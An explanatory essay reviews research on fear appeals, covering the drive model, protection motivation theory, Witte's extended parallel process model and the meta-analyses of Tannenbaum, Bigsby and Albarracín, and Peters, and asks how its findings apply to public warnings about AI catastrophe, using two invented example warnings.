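# Fear, efficacy and hope in warnings about AI catastrophe

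## What is a fear appeal, and when should it work?

A fear appeal is a message meant to persuade people by describing a danger that will follow if they do not take its advice. An anti-smoking poster showing a diseased lung is one example. Psychologists have run experiments on such messages, mostly about health, since at least 1953, and they still disagree about when scaring people works.

People who warn of an AI catastrophe (very large harm from advanced AI, up to human extinction or the permanent loss of human control) face the same problem. They have to choose how frightening to be, whether to offer a remedy, and how much hope to give. Take two invented warnings. Call this one the bare warning:

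> Companies are racing to build AI that outthinks every human. Nobody knows how to control such a system. If one escapes human control, it could kill everyone, including you and your family, and this could happen within ten years.

The treaty warning opens with the same words and then goes on:

> Governments can prevent this by treaty, as they have limited nuclear weapons. Write to your representative tonight and ask for a treaty. It takes five minutes.

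Both contain a threat, which researchers split into severity (how bad the danger is) and susceptibility (how likely it is to reach the reader). "It could kill everyone" is about severity, while "you and your family included" is meant to raise susceptibility. People can believe a danger is severe without feeling susceptible to it. *Fear Appeals*, a 2021 textbook chapter by Worthington, gives the example of a student in Florida who may well accept that falls on icy pavements kill people and still feel no danger on campus.

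Only the treaty warning includes information about efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that a recommended action would reduce the danger, and self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out. Worthington's student might think that ice cleats prevent falls but cost too much, and would then have high response efficacy and low self-efficacy. Discussing AI warnings also requires the term collective efficacy, which is the belief that a group, such as citizens or governments acting together, can achieve the result.

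A warning alone is only half a fear appeal by the usual academic definition. In *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995), the communication researcher Kim Witte describes the typical fear appeal as a threat section followed by an efficacy section. Witte adds that official risk messages often lack the efficacy section, and that this may be a key reason people react badly to them.

Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, distinguish threat, which is part of the message, from fear, which is a reader's reaction to it. They cite a study of public service announcements on AIDS in which only two-thirds of the fear appeals produced fear, while nearly all of them changed at least two emotions. So the writer of a bare warning can't assume that it will scare people, or that fear is the only emotion it will stir up.

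### From drives to parallel processes

The oldest theory, the drive model of the 1950s, treats fear as something like hunger. Fear is unpleasant, so people do whatever relieves it, and if following the advice brings relief, they learn to keep following it. In *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, Boster and Mongeau (1984) calculate the correlation between frightening content and agreement by multiplying the correlation between frightening content and felt fear by the correlation between felt fear and agreement. If those two correlations were each 0.4, say, the result would be only 0.16. The effect is positive but weak because some readers aren't frightened by the content, and some who are frightened aren't persuaded.

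But a reader of the bare warning, who has no advice to follow, can still relieve the fear by deciding that the warning is nonsense. The drive theorists knew this, and Irving Janis later proposed an inverted-U relationship between fear and persuasion, in which moderate fear works best and intense fear sets off denial.

The results of an experiment on tetanus injections are hard to explain by fear alone. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior*, Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965) varied how frightening a message was and whether it included a specific plan for getting the injection. More frightening messages improved attitudes and strengthened intentions, but they did not make people more likely to get the injection. People given the plan were more likely to get it, though only if the message had also aroused some fear.

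In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed that a frightening message starts two parallel processes. One is danger control, in which the person tries to solve the problem by seeking information about the threat and ways to avert it. The other is fear control, in which the person tries to calm the fear itself, for instance by not thinking about the subject. The two processes can interfere with each other. These terms were an advance, but Leventhal never specified which features of a message start which process. The model could therefore fit any result after the fact, and Boster and Mongeau call it unfalsifiable.

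In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), Ronald Rogers proposed that people's motivation to protect themselves is the product of three perceptions: how bad the event is, how probable it is, and how well the protective response works. *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy* (Maddux and Rogers, 1983) added self-efficacy as a fourth factor and tested the expanded theory on 153 undergraduate smokers, who read made-up essays that varied all four.

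Because the factors are multiplied, a zero for any one of them makes the product zero. If the bare warning scores 0.9 for severity, 0.5 for probability and 0 for efficacy, the product is 0. The US National Cancer Institute's *Perceived Severity* (2020) recounts that several researchers thought this reasonable, since people would have no reason to act against a danger that cannot happen or that nobody can control.

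Rogers's formula, however, cannot go below zero, so it cannot explain why frightened people in some experiments moved away from the advice. Witte proposed the extended parallel process model (EPPM) in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to account for these boomerang effects. The model combines Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's list of ingredients.

### The model step by step

A reader first judges the threat. If it seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the warning and feel neither fear nor defensiveness. Witte's example is radon, a gas that seeps into houses and causes lung cancer. In 1988 the US government told 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but hardly anyone responded, because people assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. Someone who thinks AI catastrophe is science fiction will also ignore a warning about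 it, even if the warning proposes an excellent treaty.

If the threat seems serious and close, readers then ask whether anything can avert it. When the warning doesn't say, they judge efficacy from past experience and prior beliefs. Someone who has taken part in a successful campaign might think of something to do, but most people presumably would not.

The response then depends on how efficacy compares with threat. While efficacy is greater, danger control dominates, and people change their attitudes, intentions or behaviour in line with the advice. Once threat exceeds efficacy, fear control takes over, and people avoid the subject, play it down, or reject the message as manipulative (reactance). Witte calls the crossover the critical point. A reader with moderate confidence in the treaty would become more willing to write as the threat grew, until the danger suddenly looked insurmountable,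 and would then give up.

In Witte's model, threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they deal with the danger or deny it. If a warning offers no effective way to respond, Rogers thinks making it scarier achieves nothing, while Witte thinks it does harm by pushing people toward denial.

The evidence for Witte's claim is less clear than the model's popularity suggests. Shen and Dillard reviewed pooled analyses of experiments and report that threat and efficacy each tend to add to persuasion, but that most of these analyses did not find the interaction between them that the EPPM requires. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (Hominski and Lin, 2026) still builds on the model, while also citing the critic Lucy Popova, who found no unequivocal support for its full set of twelve propositions. It seems safest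 to use the EPPM as a list of ways a warning can go wrong, and to leave open how often each one happens.

### Efficacy minus threat

Witte also proposed a way to tell which process dominates in a given person. Researchers ask about threat and efficacy on a questionnaire, add up the answers for each, and subtract the threat total from the efficacy total. The difference, called the discriminating value, predicts danger control if it is positive and fear control if it is negative.

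Witte (2010), in *Examples of items from Dr. Kim Witte*, gives sample statements about skin cancer, each rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements below are similar but about AI, with the ratings one imaginary reader might give after each warning.

| Statement | Bare warning | Treaty warning |
|---|---|---|
| I am at risk from an AI catastrophe | 5 | 5 |
| An AI catastrophe is likely in my lifetime | 4 | 4 |
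| An AI catastrophe would be severe | 7 | 7 |
| AI is a serious threat to my life | 6 | 6 |
| **Threat total** | **22** | **22** |
| An effective way to prevent it exists | 2 | 5 |
| That remedy would work in practice | 2 | 5 |
| I am able to do my part | 1 | 7 |
| Doing my part is easy for me | 2 | 6 |
| **Efficacy total** | **7** | **23** |
| **Discriminating value** | **7 − 22 = −15** | **23 − 22 = +1** |

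The totals are the same as in Witte's worked examples, which concern AIDS and condoms. A lecture from the University of Pittsburgh bases its practical advice on the sign. If it is positive, a message can emphasize the threat more, as long as it keeps the efficacy information. If it is negative, the message should cover only efficacy, because people are already too scared.

The treaty warning's margin is small. If a more lurid version raised the two susceptibility answers by a point each, the total would drop to −1 and the prediction would reverse. This arithmetic is only illustrative, because a point of threat and a point of efficacy are not the same unit. Witte's actual formula deals with this by first standardising both scores, expressing each person's score as a distance from the group's average.

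Standardising also makes the values average zero in any group, so roughly half of every audience will be classed as in "fear control", however calm or terrified the audience is as a whole. The students in Witte's two pilot studies split 20 to 19 and 78 to 67. The formula can rank people within an audience, but to compare two AI warnings, a researcher would have to pool the readers of both before standardising.

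The pilots gave it modest support. Students with positive values had better attitudes to condoms in both studies, but neither their intentions nor their reported condom use six weeks later differed reliably from the other students'. In the larger study they were also slightly more inclined to dismiss the message as overblown, contrary to the theory. Witte called the results preliminary.

### Why AI is a hard case

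Sunscreen, condoms and ice cleats protect against well-documented dangers, and people warned about those dangers can buy the remedy in a shop. AI catastrophe is not well documented, and no shop sells a remedy for it.

Witte sorted hazards using Paul Slovic's research on how laypeople see risk, which rates hazards by how much people dread them and how unknown they seem. Witte suggested that dreaded hazards feel highly threatening and that unknown ones leave people feeling powerless. Reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology fall into the worst category, with high threat and low efficacy. Witte admitted that the match is imperfect, but AI catastrophe would surely fall into the same category. *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)* (2020) applied the same reasoning to AI early on: fear arises when a person sees a threat as relevant and sees no way to avoid it.

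People near such hazards seem to know what information they lack. After the Chernobyl accident, European authorities reassured the public about their own reactors. A poll near two French nuclear power stations, which Witte quotes, found that 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. About 40% wanted to know how the public would be protected if one happened, and another 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity.

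The lack of precedent affects the threat side too. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to read off a frequency, so people's sense of the likelihood can move a long way in an evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard, after which the audience's median estimate of existential risk from AI developed unimpeded had gone from 50% to 70%. These were people who had chosen to attend, and the shift was smaller among those who already knew the subject. That fits with *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey in which AI experts read articles on AI safety and moved so little that the data could not establish any effect. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that a person gives to an AI catastrophe.)

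Perceived severity, by contrast, can hardly go any higher. When Witte asked students how serious AIDS was, nearly all of them chose the top of the scale, and their answers varied only when Witte had them rank it against drowning, torture and live burial in sand. People would presumably rate human extinction at the top too. A speaker can therefore readily raise only the perceived likelihood of the threat, and doing so quickly, without offering a remedy to match, pushes the audience towards Witte's critical point.

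Witte quotes the risk consultant Peter Sandman as saying that radon "requires individual rather than government action." AI requires the opposite, because only governments and companies can do what the treaty warning asks for. A reader's letter helps only if enough others join in, policy then changes, and the new policy works. Suppose a reader puts the chances of these steps at 30%, 20% and 50%. The chance of all three is then 3%, and the reader's own letter, as one among many thousands, would contribute only a tiny share of that.

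This makes response efficacy ambiguous in a way it wasn't for sunscreen. The questions in the table were about whether an effective remedy exists, and the imaginary reader, thinking of a treaty, answered 5 and 5. Witte's skin cancer question is more personal: "My using sunscreen is effective in preventing skin cancer." If the AI question were worded that way ("My writing to my representative is effective in preventing an AI catastrophe"), the same reader might well answer 2 and 1. Efficacy would fall from 23 to 16 and the discriminating value from +1 to −6, which would reverse the prediction for the same person and message. Any experiment on AI warnings that reports "efficacy" needs to be checked for which of the two questions participants answered.

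Collective efficacy covers the middle of the chain. A message can try to strengthen it directly, for example by stating how many people have already written or by naming a case in which public pressure changed a law. Worthington recommends showing that the advice has worked before. No treaty has averted an AI catastrophe, so the treaty warning has to take its precedent from nuclear weapons, and readers may or may not accept the comparison.

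Defining success is also a problem. Witte lists "angry protests" by people who live beside a reactor as a form of reactance, and therefore as fear control. But if only the government can remove the danger, protesting may be a citizen's most direct form of danger control. A researcher who applied Witte's categories to AI would count a march on parliament as a sign that the warning had failed.

### Reading an effect size

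Most experiments on these questions report an effect size called d. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains it as the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individuals spread around the average. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales.

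Fear appeals outside AI have had an average effect of around d = 0.29. If people's answers on a seven-point scale of concern had a standard deviation of 1.5, an effect of that size would raise the average by a bit over 0.4 of a point. A randomly chosen person who saw the message would score higher than a randomly chosen person who did not about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. At d = 0.5 the figure is 64%. *Not normal* (Perugini, Calignano and Pastore, 2026) gives the conversion, which is to divide d by the square root of 2 and look up the result on the normal curve. The conversion assumes bell-shaped scores, and in the paper's simulations it became unreliable when scores were lopsided or one group's scores were much more spread out than the other's. Ratings of how bad extinction would be are likely to be very lopsided, so the 58% is a rough guide.

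By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens calls these benchmarks arbitrary and notes that an intervention which reliably cut suicides would matter a great deal even at d = 0.1. For AI warnings, how much an effect matters depends largely on what the experimenters measured, since moving people's answers on a scale of concern by 0.29 is far easier than getting them to write the letter.

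## What do experiments on fear appeals outside AI show?

Most researchers agree that frightening messages persuade people slightly on average, and more when they come with a remedy. Some think warnings without a remedy still help a little, while others think they do nothing or make matters worse.

Both camps rely on meta-analyses, which convert the results of many experiments to a common measure, such as d, and average them, giving larger experiments more weight. The average depends on which experiments the researchers include and which outcomes they count, and these choices explain much of the disagreement.

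### The average effect

The average of d = 0.29 comes from *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), which pooled 248 separate samples from 127 articles, with 27,372 people in all. In every experiment, one group received a message meant to frighten, and a comparison group received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average combines effects on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, depending on what each study measured. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.22 to 0.35, so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

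It is less clear whom the 0.29 figure applies to. The average effect was 0.34 in the 145 samples of university students but only 0.14 in the 45 samples from the general population, which is the audience an AI campaign would want. The two confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain the gap, but an estimate for a public campaign should probably be somewhat lower than 0.29. In about four in five samples, people answered on the day they saw the message, so most of the evidence doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

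A weak average effect might mean that many of the messages failed to alarm anyone. *Does heightening risk appraisals change people's intentions and behavior?* (Sheeran and colleagues, 2014) avoids this problem by including only experiments that measurably raised people's sense of risk. The average effect was still only 0.31 on intentions and 0.23 on behaviour, so heightening people's sense of risk changes rather little by itself.

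The effect of a fear appeal seems to depend partly on which aspects of the threat it stresses. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no effect on behaviour distinguishable from zero when messages stressed only how severe a danger was. Messages did change behaviour when they also stressed susceptibility, meaning how likely the danger was to affect the audience. This is mildly encouraging for people who warn about AI, because they have to address likelihood anyway.

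### What a remedy adds

The EPPM predicts that more threat helps when efficacy is high and hurts when it is low. This interaction is a stronger claim than that including a remedy helps.

In *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, Witte and Allen (2000) sorted messages by how frightening they were and how much efficacy they conveyed. Strong fear with high efficacy went with the most behaviour change, and strong fear with low efficacy went with the most defensive responses. But Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) point out in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* that a message counted as "high efficacy" if it covered response efficacy, self-efficacy or both, so the analysis couldn't show which kind mattered.

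*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) used much stricter criteria. It included only full factorial experiments, which test all four combinations of high and low threat and efficacy, and only those that measured behaviour rather than attitudes or intentions. Only six studies from decades of research qualified. In these, threat and efficacy each changed behaviour only when the other was high (d = 0.31 for threat and d = 0.71 for efficacy).

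Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, report an effect of −0.31 for threat when efficacy was low, from the same six studies. These three numbers give a rough position for each group. If the group with low threat and low efficacy is set at zero, the group with high threat and low efficacy is at −0.31. Efficacy adds 0.71 when threat is high, which puts the group with high threat and high efficacy at 0.40. Threat adds 0.31 when efficacy is high, so the group with low threat and high efficacy must be at about 0.09.

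| | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|
| **Low threat** | 0 | 0.09 |
| **High threat** | −0.31 | 0.40 |

The table is only a sketch, because pooled effects don't add up this neatly in practice. Its pattern matches the EPPM, including the boomerang in the lower left corner, where the bare warning would go. However, the −0.31 is not statistically significant. Brewer and colleagues also list a version of the analysis with one more study, seven in total, in which the figure is −0.14. A result that changes this much with one added study is weak evidence.

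Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data and reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Fear appeals that included a statement about efficacy had an average effect of 0.43, while those without one had an effect of 0.21, still clearly above zero. These results support what they call the weak hypothesis, that fear appeals work less well without efficacy statements, rather than the strong hypothesis, that they backfire without them.

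However, the 0.43 and the 0.21 come from different experiments, which were not randomly assigned to include efficacy statements. Researchers who included them may also have picked easier topics or written better messages. Tannenbaum and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons are only correlational.

Experiments that vary efficacy directly avoid the problem, and they suggest that the remedy matters even more. One antismoking study in the 2015 collection, by Wong and Cappella, tested threatening messages on smokers. The more threatening version had no effect on intentions to quit without efficacy information (d = −0.01), but an effect of 0.81 with it. Bigsby and Albarracín found 19 comparisons in which everyone read a frightening message and only the efficacy information differed. The version with positive efficacy information did better by 0.79 on average, close to the 0.71 that Peters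 and colleagues found. Some of the comparison groups read that the remedy did *not* work, which must inflate the 0.79 somewhat. Still, adding a remedy to a frightening message seems to have at least twice the effect of making a message more frightening. If the same held for AI warnings, the sentences about the treaty would add more to their effect than the sentences about extinction.

### Response efficacy or self-efficacy?

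In the treaty warning, "Governments can prevent this by treaty" is about response efficacy, and "It takes five minutes" is about self-efficacy. According to the EPPM, a message needs both. Witte and Allen found the two kinds of statement about equally useful.

Bigsby and Albarracín tried to separate the effects of information about response efficacy (whether the remedy works) and self-efficacy (whether the reader can carry it out). They collected 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants and counted only effects on intentions and behaviour, not attitudes. The overall effect was 0.31. Their coders read each message, or a description of it, and noted whether it contained positive, negative or no information about each kind of efficacy. Fear appeals that said the remedy works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for those that gave no information about whether it works. The effect was 0.29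 with information about the reader's own ability and 0.31 without it. They recommend always including positive response efficacy information.

That doesn't show self-efficacy is useless. Two-thirds of the messages contained no self-efficacy information, and most of the rest combined it with information about response efficacy. Only one study, by Wurtele and Maddux in 1987 on women's intentions to exercise, had varied self-efficacy separately. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the effect of a more threatening message in that study as 1.42 with no efficacy information, −0.11 with self-efficacy information alone, 0.75 with response efficacy information alone and 1.22 with both. No theory in this field predicts that order, but it may be due to chance, since each figure is based on 40 women and has a margin of error of roughly ±0.6.

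The work of Sheeran and colleagues points the other way. Interventions that raised both perceived risk and response efficacy had an effect of 0.38. When self-efficacy rose as well, the effect on intentions was 0.98, the largest in their analysis, and the effect on behaviour was 0.45. The most likely explanation for the conflict is that the two teams measured different things. Sheeran and colleagues looked at experiments in which people's confidence in their own ability had gone up, while Bigsby and Albarracín looked at whether the message contained words about that ability. A message in one study of bulimia included the words "It'll be easy, don't worry", but telling people that something is easy may not convince them.

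An experiment by Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, fits this explanation. They gave 230 adults in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross course on preventing heart disease, cancer and similar illnesses. One version only described the dangers. The other two added practical advice, such as how to do squats and what counts as a serving of vegetables, either before or after the frightening videos. The three versions produced no significant differences. But participants who felt more capable and had more faith in the remedy were more ready to change their habits, whichever version they had seen. The study was too small to settle much, because it could detect a difference of about d = 0.5 but would have needed roughly 325 people per group to detect the gap of 0.22 that Tannenbaum and colleagues found.

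For AI, the difference between what a message says and what people believe may matter less for self-efficacy. Nearly everyone already believes they can write a letter, so a message can do little to raise that belief. Bigsby and Albarracín mention such a ceiling as one reason efficacy information sometimes adds nothing. People are likely to doubt instead whether the letter, or the treaty, would do any good.

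### What is left of the EPPM

These results suggest a simpler model than Witte's, in which threat helps a little, a believable remedy helps more, and one kind of efficacy may be enough. The average results show no sign of a critical point beyond which people turn against the message.

Bigsby and Albarracín also looked at fear appeals that cast doubt on the remedy, for example by warning that people can catch HIV while using a condom. Under the EPPM, these should have backfired, but they still had an effect of 0.23 in the direction of the advice. This finding is relevant to the bare warning, which contains a sentence of this type ("Nobody knows how to control such a system"), but it rests on only 17 comparisons. Bigsby and Albarracín also suspect that researchers wrote the frightening messages more carefully than the dull ones, which would make any fear appeal look more effective.

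An average can also hide a boomerang effect among some readers. Suppose a warning without a remedy moves 70% of readers by 0.4 towards the advice and pushes 30% away by 0.3. The average is then 0.19, about what Tannenbaum and colleagues report for such messages, even though 30% of readers reacted as Witte feared. A meta-analysis that measures only attitudes, intentions and behaviour also misses people who stop thinking about the subject.

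In a 2012 review, Popova wrote that researchers had left many of the model's predictions untested, and later work has done little to fix this. The EPPM is a theory about what happens inside a frightened person, yet only 71 of the 248 samples in the 2015 meta-analysis included any measure of fear. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite Popova in saying that the mechanisms still need more study. Bigsby and Albarracín cite the same review to explain that researchers are reluctant, for ethical reasons, to frighten people and then tell them that nothing can help. This combination therefore has the least data, although it matters most for judging the bare warning.

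### The "false belief" dispute

In a paper subtitled "The false belief in fear appeals", Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that scaring people changes their behaviour only "under specific, rare circumstances", that the evidence does not support positive effects, and that health psychologists were promoting the method anyway. Three of the five writers had produced the 2013 meta-analysis. Seven groups of researchers published replies.

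Much of the debate was about photographs of diseased organs on cigarette packs. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, reduces the case against the photographs to two premises: that no convincing experiment shows fear appeals work on people with low self-efficacy, and that smokers have low self-efficacy for quitting.

In response, Brewer and colleagues randomly assigned 2,149 American smokers to carry packs with either pictorial warnings or the old text warnings for four weeks. Smokers with the pictures made more attempts to quit, and more of them stayed off cigarettes for at least a week. The packs gave no helpline number or encouragement. The pictures seem to have worked by making people feel afraid, disgusted and sad. They didn't change how risky smokers thought smoking was, which doesn't fit easily with any theory built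 on perceived threat.

The trial shows that a frightening message without a remedy can change what people do. It doesn't quite meet Kok's challenge, because it did not compare smokers who thought they could quit with smokers who thought they couldn't. It is also weak evidence about one-off warnings, such as an essay about AI, because a pack-a-day smoker saw the picture about 600 times in the month, each time with a cigarette at hand.

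Brewer and colleagues also compared the pooled results. The first three rows below use data from Tannenbaum and colleagues, and the last uses the six factorial studies.

| Outcome | With efficacy message | Without efficacy message |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes (110 studies) | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Intentions (161 studies) | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Behaviour (70 studies) | 0.43 | 0.14 (not significant) |
| Behaviour (6 factorial studies) | 0.31 | −0.31 (not significant) |

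The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. If one counts only behaviour, as Kok's group insists, even the large and favourable collection shows no reliable effect without an efficacy message. Counting attitudes and intentions as well gives a small positive effect. Brewer and colleagues conclude that fear without efficacy can "motivate behavior change", but the evidence in this table is much stronger for attitudes and intentions than for behaviour.

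The findings depend as much on which studies are included as on which outcome is measured. On the website Sciencer (2016), a researcher who worked on the 2013 meta-analysis explained that earlier reviews had not selected studies rigorously enough, and that only experiments that also boosted people's confidence could show whether fear works. This rule excludes a lot of badly designed research, but the six studies that remain are too few to distinguish a real boomerang effect from noise.

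The sides also mean different things by low efficacy. Kok and colleagues mean people who doubt that they can cope, while Tannenbaum and colleagues coded messages that lacked an efficacy statement. Many readers of those messages will have felt able to cope already. A fear appeal about tetanus, for example, can leave out "you can get a vaccination" because readers already know it. With AI, the two meanings nearly coincide, because a reader whose warning offers no remedy probably doesn't know of one. Kok's pessimism is therefore more relevant to AI warnings that offer no remedy than to most health messages.

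There is hardly any dispute about practical advice. Brewer and colleagues agree with Kok that efficacy messages should accompany fear whenever possible. PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015) reports that Dolores Albarracín, who worked on both the 2015 and 2022 meta-analyses, advised against relying on fear alone and thought teaching people the skills they need would usually work better.

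Intuition is a poor guide to the effects of fear appeals. For *Reactions to threatening health messages*, members of Kok's group asked people to predict the effects of health booklets that other researchers had already tested. The participants expected the highly threatening booklets to raise readers' sense of risk and get better ratings, but the original experiments had found the opposite on both measures. An AI campaigner's feeling that a terrifying draft will be effective may be no more reliable.

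### From health to the environment, and to AI

None of these meta-analyses has a category for AI, and about 80% of the messages in the 2022 study concern health. The average effect in that study varies a lot by topic. It was 0.55 for fear appeals about cancer; 0.52 for those about vaccines, other diseases and weight; 0.32 for HIV; and 0.27 for smoking.

Environmental topics are the closest on the list to AI, since they also depend on many people acting together. Their average effect was 0.06, which means someone who saw the frightening message would outscore someone who didn't about 52% of the time, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. The published confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.11 looks too narrow for 2,228 participants. Sampling error alone should put about 0.08 on either side of the average, so the true effect could well be zero.

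Tannenbaum and colleagues found an effect of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, and no difference between health messages (0.28) and all others (0.31). Part of the gap between 0.24 and 0.06 may arise because the 2015 average includes attitudes, which are easier to change, while the 2022 average excludes them and adjusts for how much efficacy information the messages contained. Both figures are based on few studies (13 in 2015 and 11 in 2022). The confidence interval for the 0.24 runs from 0.02 to 0.45, so the two results do not contradict each other, but they leave open whether fear appeals about shared dangers work about as well as other fear appeals or hardly at all.

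Messages about dental hygiene averaged only 0.10, even though people can look after their teeth on their own, so the collective nature of environmental problems may not explain the low figure for that topic. Researchers have not identified what makes some topics harder than others, and so they cannot predict where AI would fall.

Newer reviews don't fill the gap. Research on fear appeals boomed during the pandemic, and 42 of the 54 articles covered by *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* were published between 2020 and 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured behaviour. In that study, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated. Leventhal and colleagues found much the same for tetanus in 1965. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025)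 pools 35 studies on a related question, how people react to health messages whose wording threatens their freedom.

Fear appeals that asked for a single action, such as getting a vaccination, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for those that asked people to keep something up, such as exercising. This looks favourable for AI campaigns that ask people to write to a representative, but less so for those that need people to stay involved until a treaty passes. Again, the comparison is between studies that may have differed in other ways.

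Response efficacy, the best-supported part of a fear appeal, is harder to apply to AI warnings. Bigsby and Albarracín counted a message as having it when the message explicitly stated that the recommended action works. A doctor can say that about a tetanus vaccination, but nobody can honestly say that a letter will prevent an AI catastrophe, and the claim that a treaty would prevent one is a forecast about governments. An honest AI warning can explain why a treaty might work and how letters could help bring it about, but the experiments in these meta-analyses mostly tested messages with much firmer promises about the recommended action.

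## Does a more frightening message persuade more, or does it backfire?

On average, frightening messages persuade slightly better than mild ones. That doesn't tell a campaigner whether to make an already frightening warning worse. Researchers have proposed three curves for the relationship between fear and persuasion:

| Proposed curve | From low to moderate fear | From moderate to high fear |
|---|---|---|
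| Rising | More persuasion | More persuasion |
| Inverted U | More persuasion | Less persuasion |
| Rising, then flat | More persuasion | No change |

All three agree that moderate fear beats low fear, so only a comparison of moderate with high fear can tell them apart.

### Where the inverted U came from

In 1953 the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach recorded three versions of a 15-minute lecture on dental hygiene, all giving the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body. The moderate version described the same dangers factually, and the minimal version rarely mentioned them. The participants were 200 high-school students in Connecticut, including a control group.

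According to William Allen's summary in *Attitude and Opinion Change*, students thought the strong version was more interesting, but they disliked it most and complained most about its content. Students who heard the minimal version followed the advice most closely, while the strong version produced no significant change in dental habits. The minimal group was also least swayed by a later message that contradicted the lecture. Janis and Feshbach concluded that strong fear weakens a message if its reassurances don't relieve the fear, because people who stay tense want to ignore or play down the threat.

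The least frightening version worked best in this experiment, which none of the three curves obviously predicts. Janis later proposed the inverted U, whose peak depends on the topic, the situation and the person. Boster and Mongeau describe this as a family of curves. The proposal is hard to refute because a researcher can say the audience hadn't reached its peak if more fear helps, or had passed it if more fear hurts.

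Boster and Mongeau also describe an explanation by Higbee that seems relevant to AI. As a message gets more frightening, the danger seems worse but also less likely. Suppose motivation depends on severity times probability. A reader might give AI-driven job losses a severity of 3 and a probability of 0.6, an AI attack on power grids 6 and 0.5, and human extinction 10 and 0.1. The products are 1.8, 3.0 and 1.0, so the power grid warning would motivate the reader most and the extinction warning least, even without panic or denial.

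Later experiments had mixed results on whether strong fear makes a message less persuasive. *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals* mentions several successful replications of the dental study, but also experiments by Leventhal's and Insko's teams in which stronger fear persuaded more. Dental hygiene may also have been an unrepresentative topic. In the 2015 meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues, fear appeals about it had an average effect of only 0.06, the lowest of any topic.

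### Moderate fear against high fear

Tannenbaum and colleagues ran the best available test of the three curves. Because research teams may differ in what they call a "moderate" or "mild" message, they used only experiments with at least three levels of fear and compared the highest level with the middle one. Across 21 such samples, the average difference was d = −0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24.

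This fits the curve that rises and then flattens. Across the whole collection, more frightening messages persuaded more than less frightening ones, by 0.29, but going from moderate to high fear seems to add nothing. Tannenbaum and colleagues suggest that fear has a maximum effective value, and they tell practitioners that exceeding it neither helps nor harms.

The interval is too wide to rule out that a more frightening message could do harm. On a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5, the interval runs from a loss of about half a point to a gain of about a third of a point. A true effect at the bottom would cancel the average benefit of a fear appeal, and one at the top would nearly double it.

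The 21 results are also inconsistent. High fear did better than moderate fear in nine samples, worse in ten, and the same in two. The most extreme result, −2.58, comes from just 59 people in the 1965 tetanus study. The simple average of the other 20 is +0.06, so the flat curve doesn't depend on that one result. In a 1966 experiment by Chu, going from moderate to high fear changed behaviour by 1.06 when efficacy was low, −0.18 when it was medium and 0.36 when it was high. The EPPM predicts nearly the opposite, that fear backfires when efficacy is low.

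A flat average could also mean that the "high fear" messages scared people no more than the moderate ones did. Tannenbaum and colleagues raise this possibility and can't rule it out, because most experiments didn't measure fear.

### Are the messages in experiments frightening enough?

Defenders of the inverted U have long argued that experiments don't frighten people enough to pass the peak, either because ethics committees wouldn't allow it or because a leaflet can only do so much. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals?* (Dillard and Li, 2020) tested this by comparing the fear people reported after reading experimental messages with the fear other people reported during wars, hurricanes and similar events. Fear scored 2.15 for the messages and 2.01 for the real events on the study's measure of intensity. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Li and Dillard argue that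 a downturn would have shown up by now if it existed, and that scarier messages are likely to persuade more.

The comparison is less convincing than it looks. People rated their own fear, and "very fearful" probably means something different to someone reading a leaflet about chlamydia than to someone sitting through a hurricane. Even if the messages were terrifying, evidence that persuasion doesn't fall at high levels of fear wouldn't show that it keeps rising. Li and Dillard cite a study of sunscreen advertisements by Yoon and Tinkham in which the scariest version did best. But Tannenbaum and colleagues list four comparisons of high with moderate fear from a paper by the same researchers, and the average effect is about zero.

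### Fear that rises and then falls

Shen and Dillard argue that most of this research has compared fear across people, when the drive model describes how one person's fear changes over time. In the model, fear rises and is then relieved by following the advice, so testing it requires measuring each person's fear before, during and after the message. A typical experiment measures fear only once and tests whether the most frightened people are the most persuaded.

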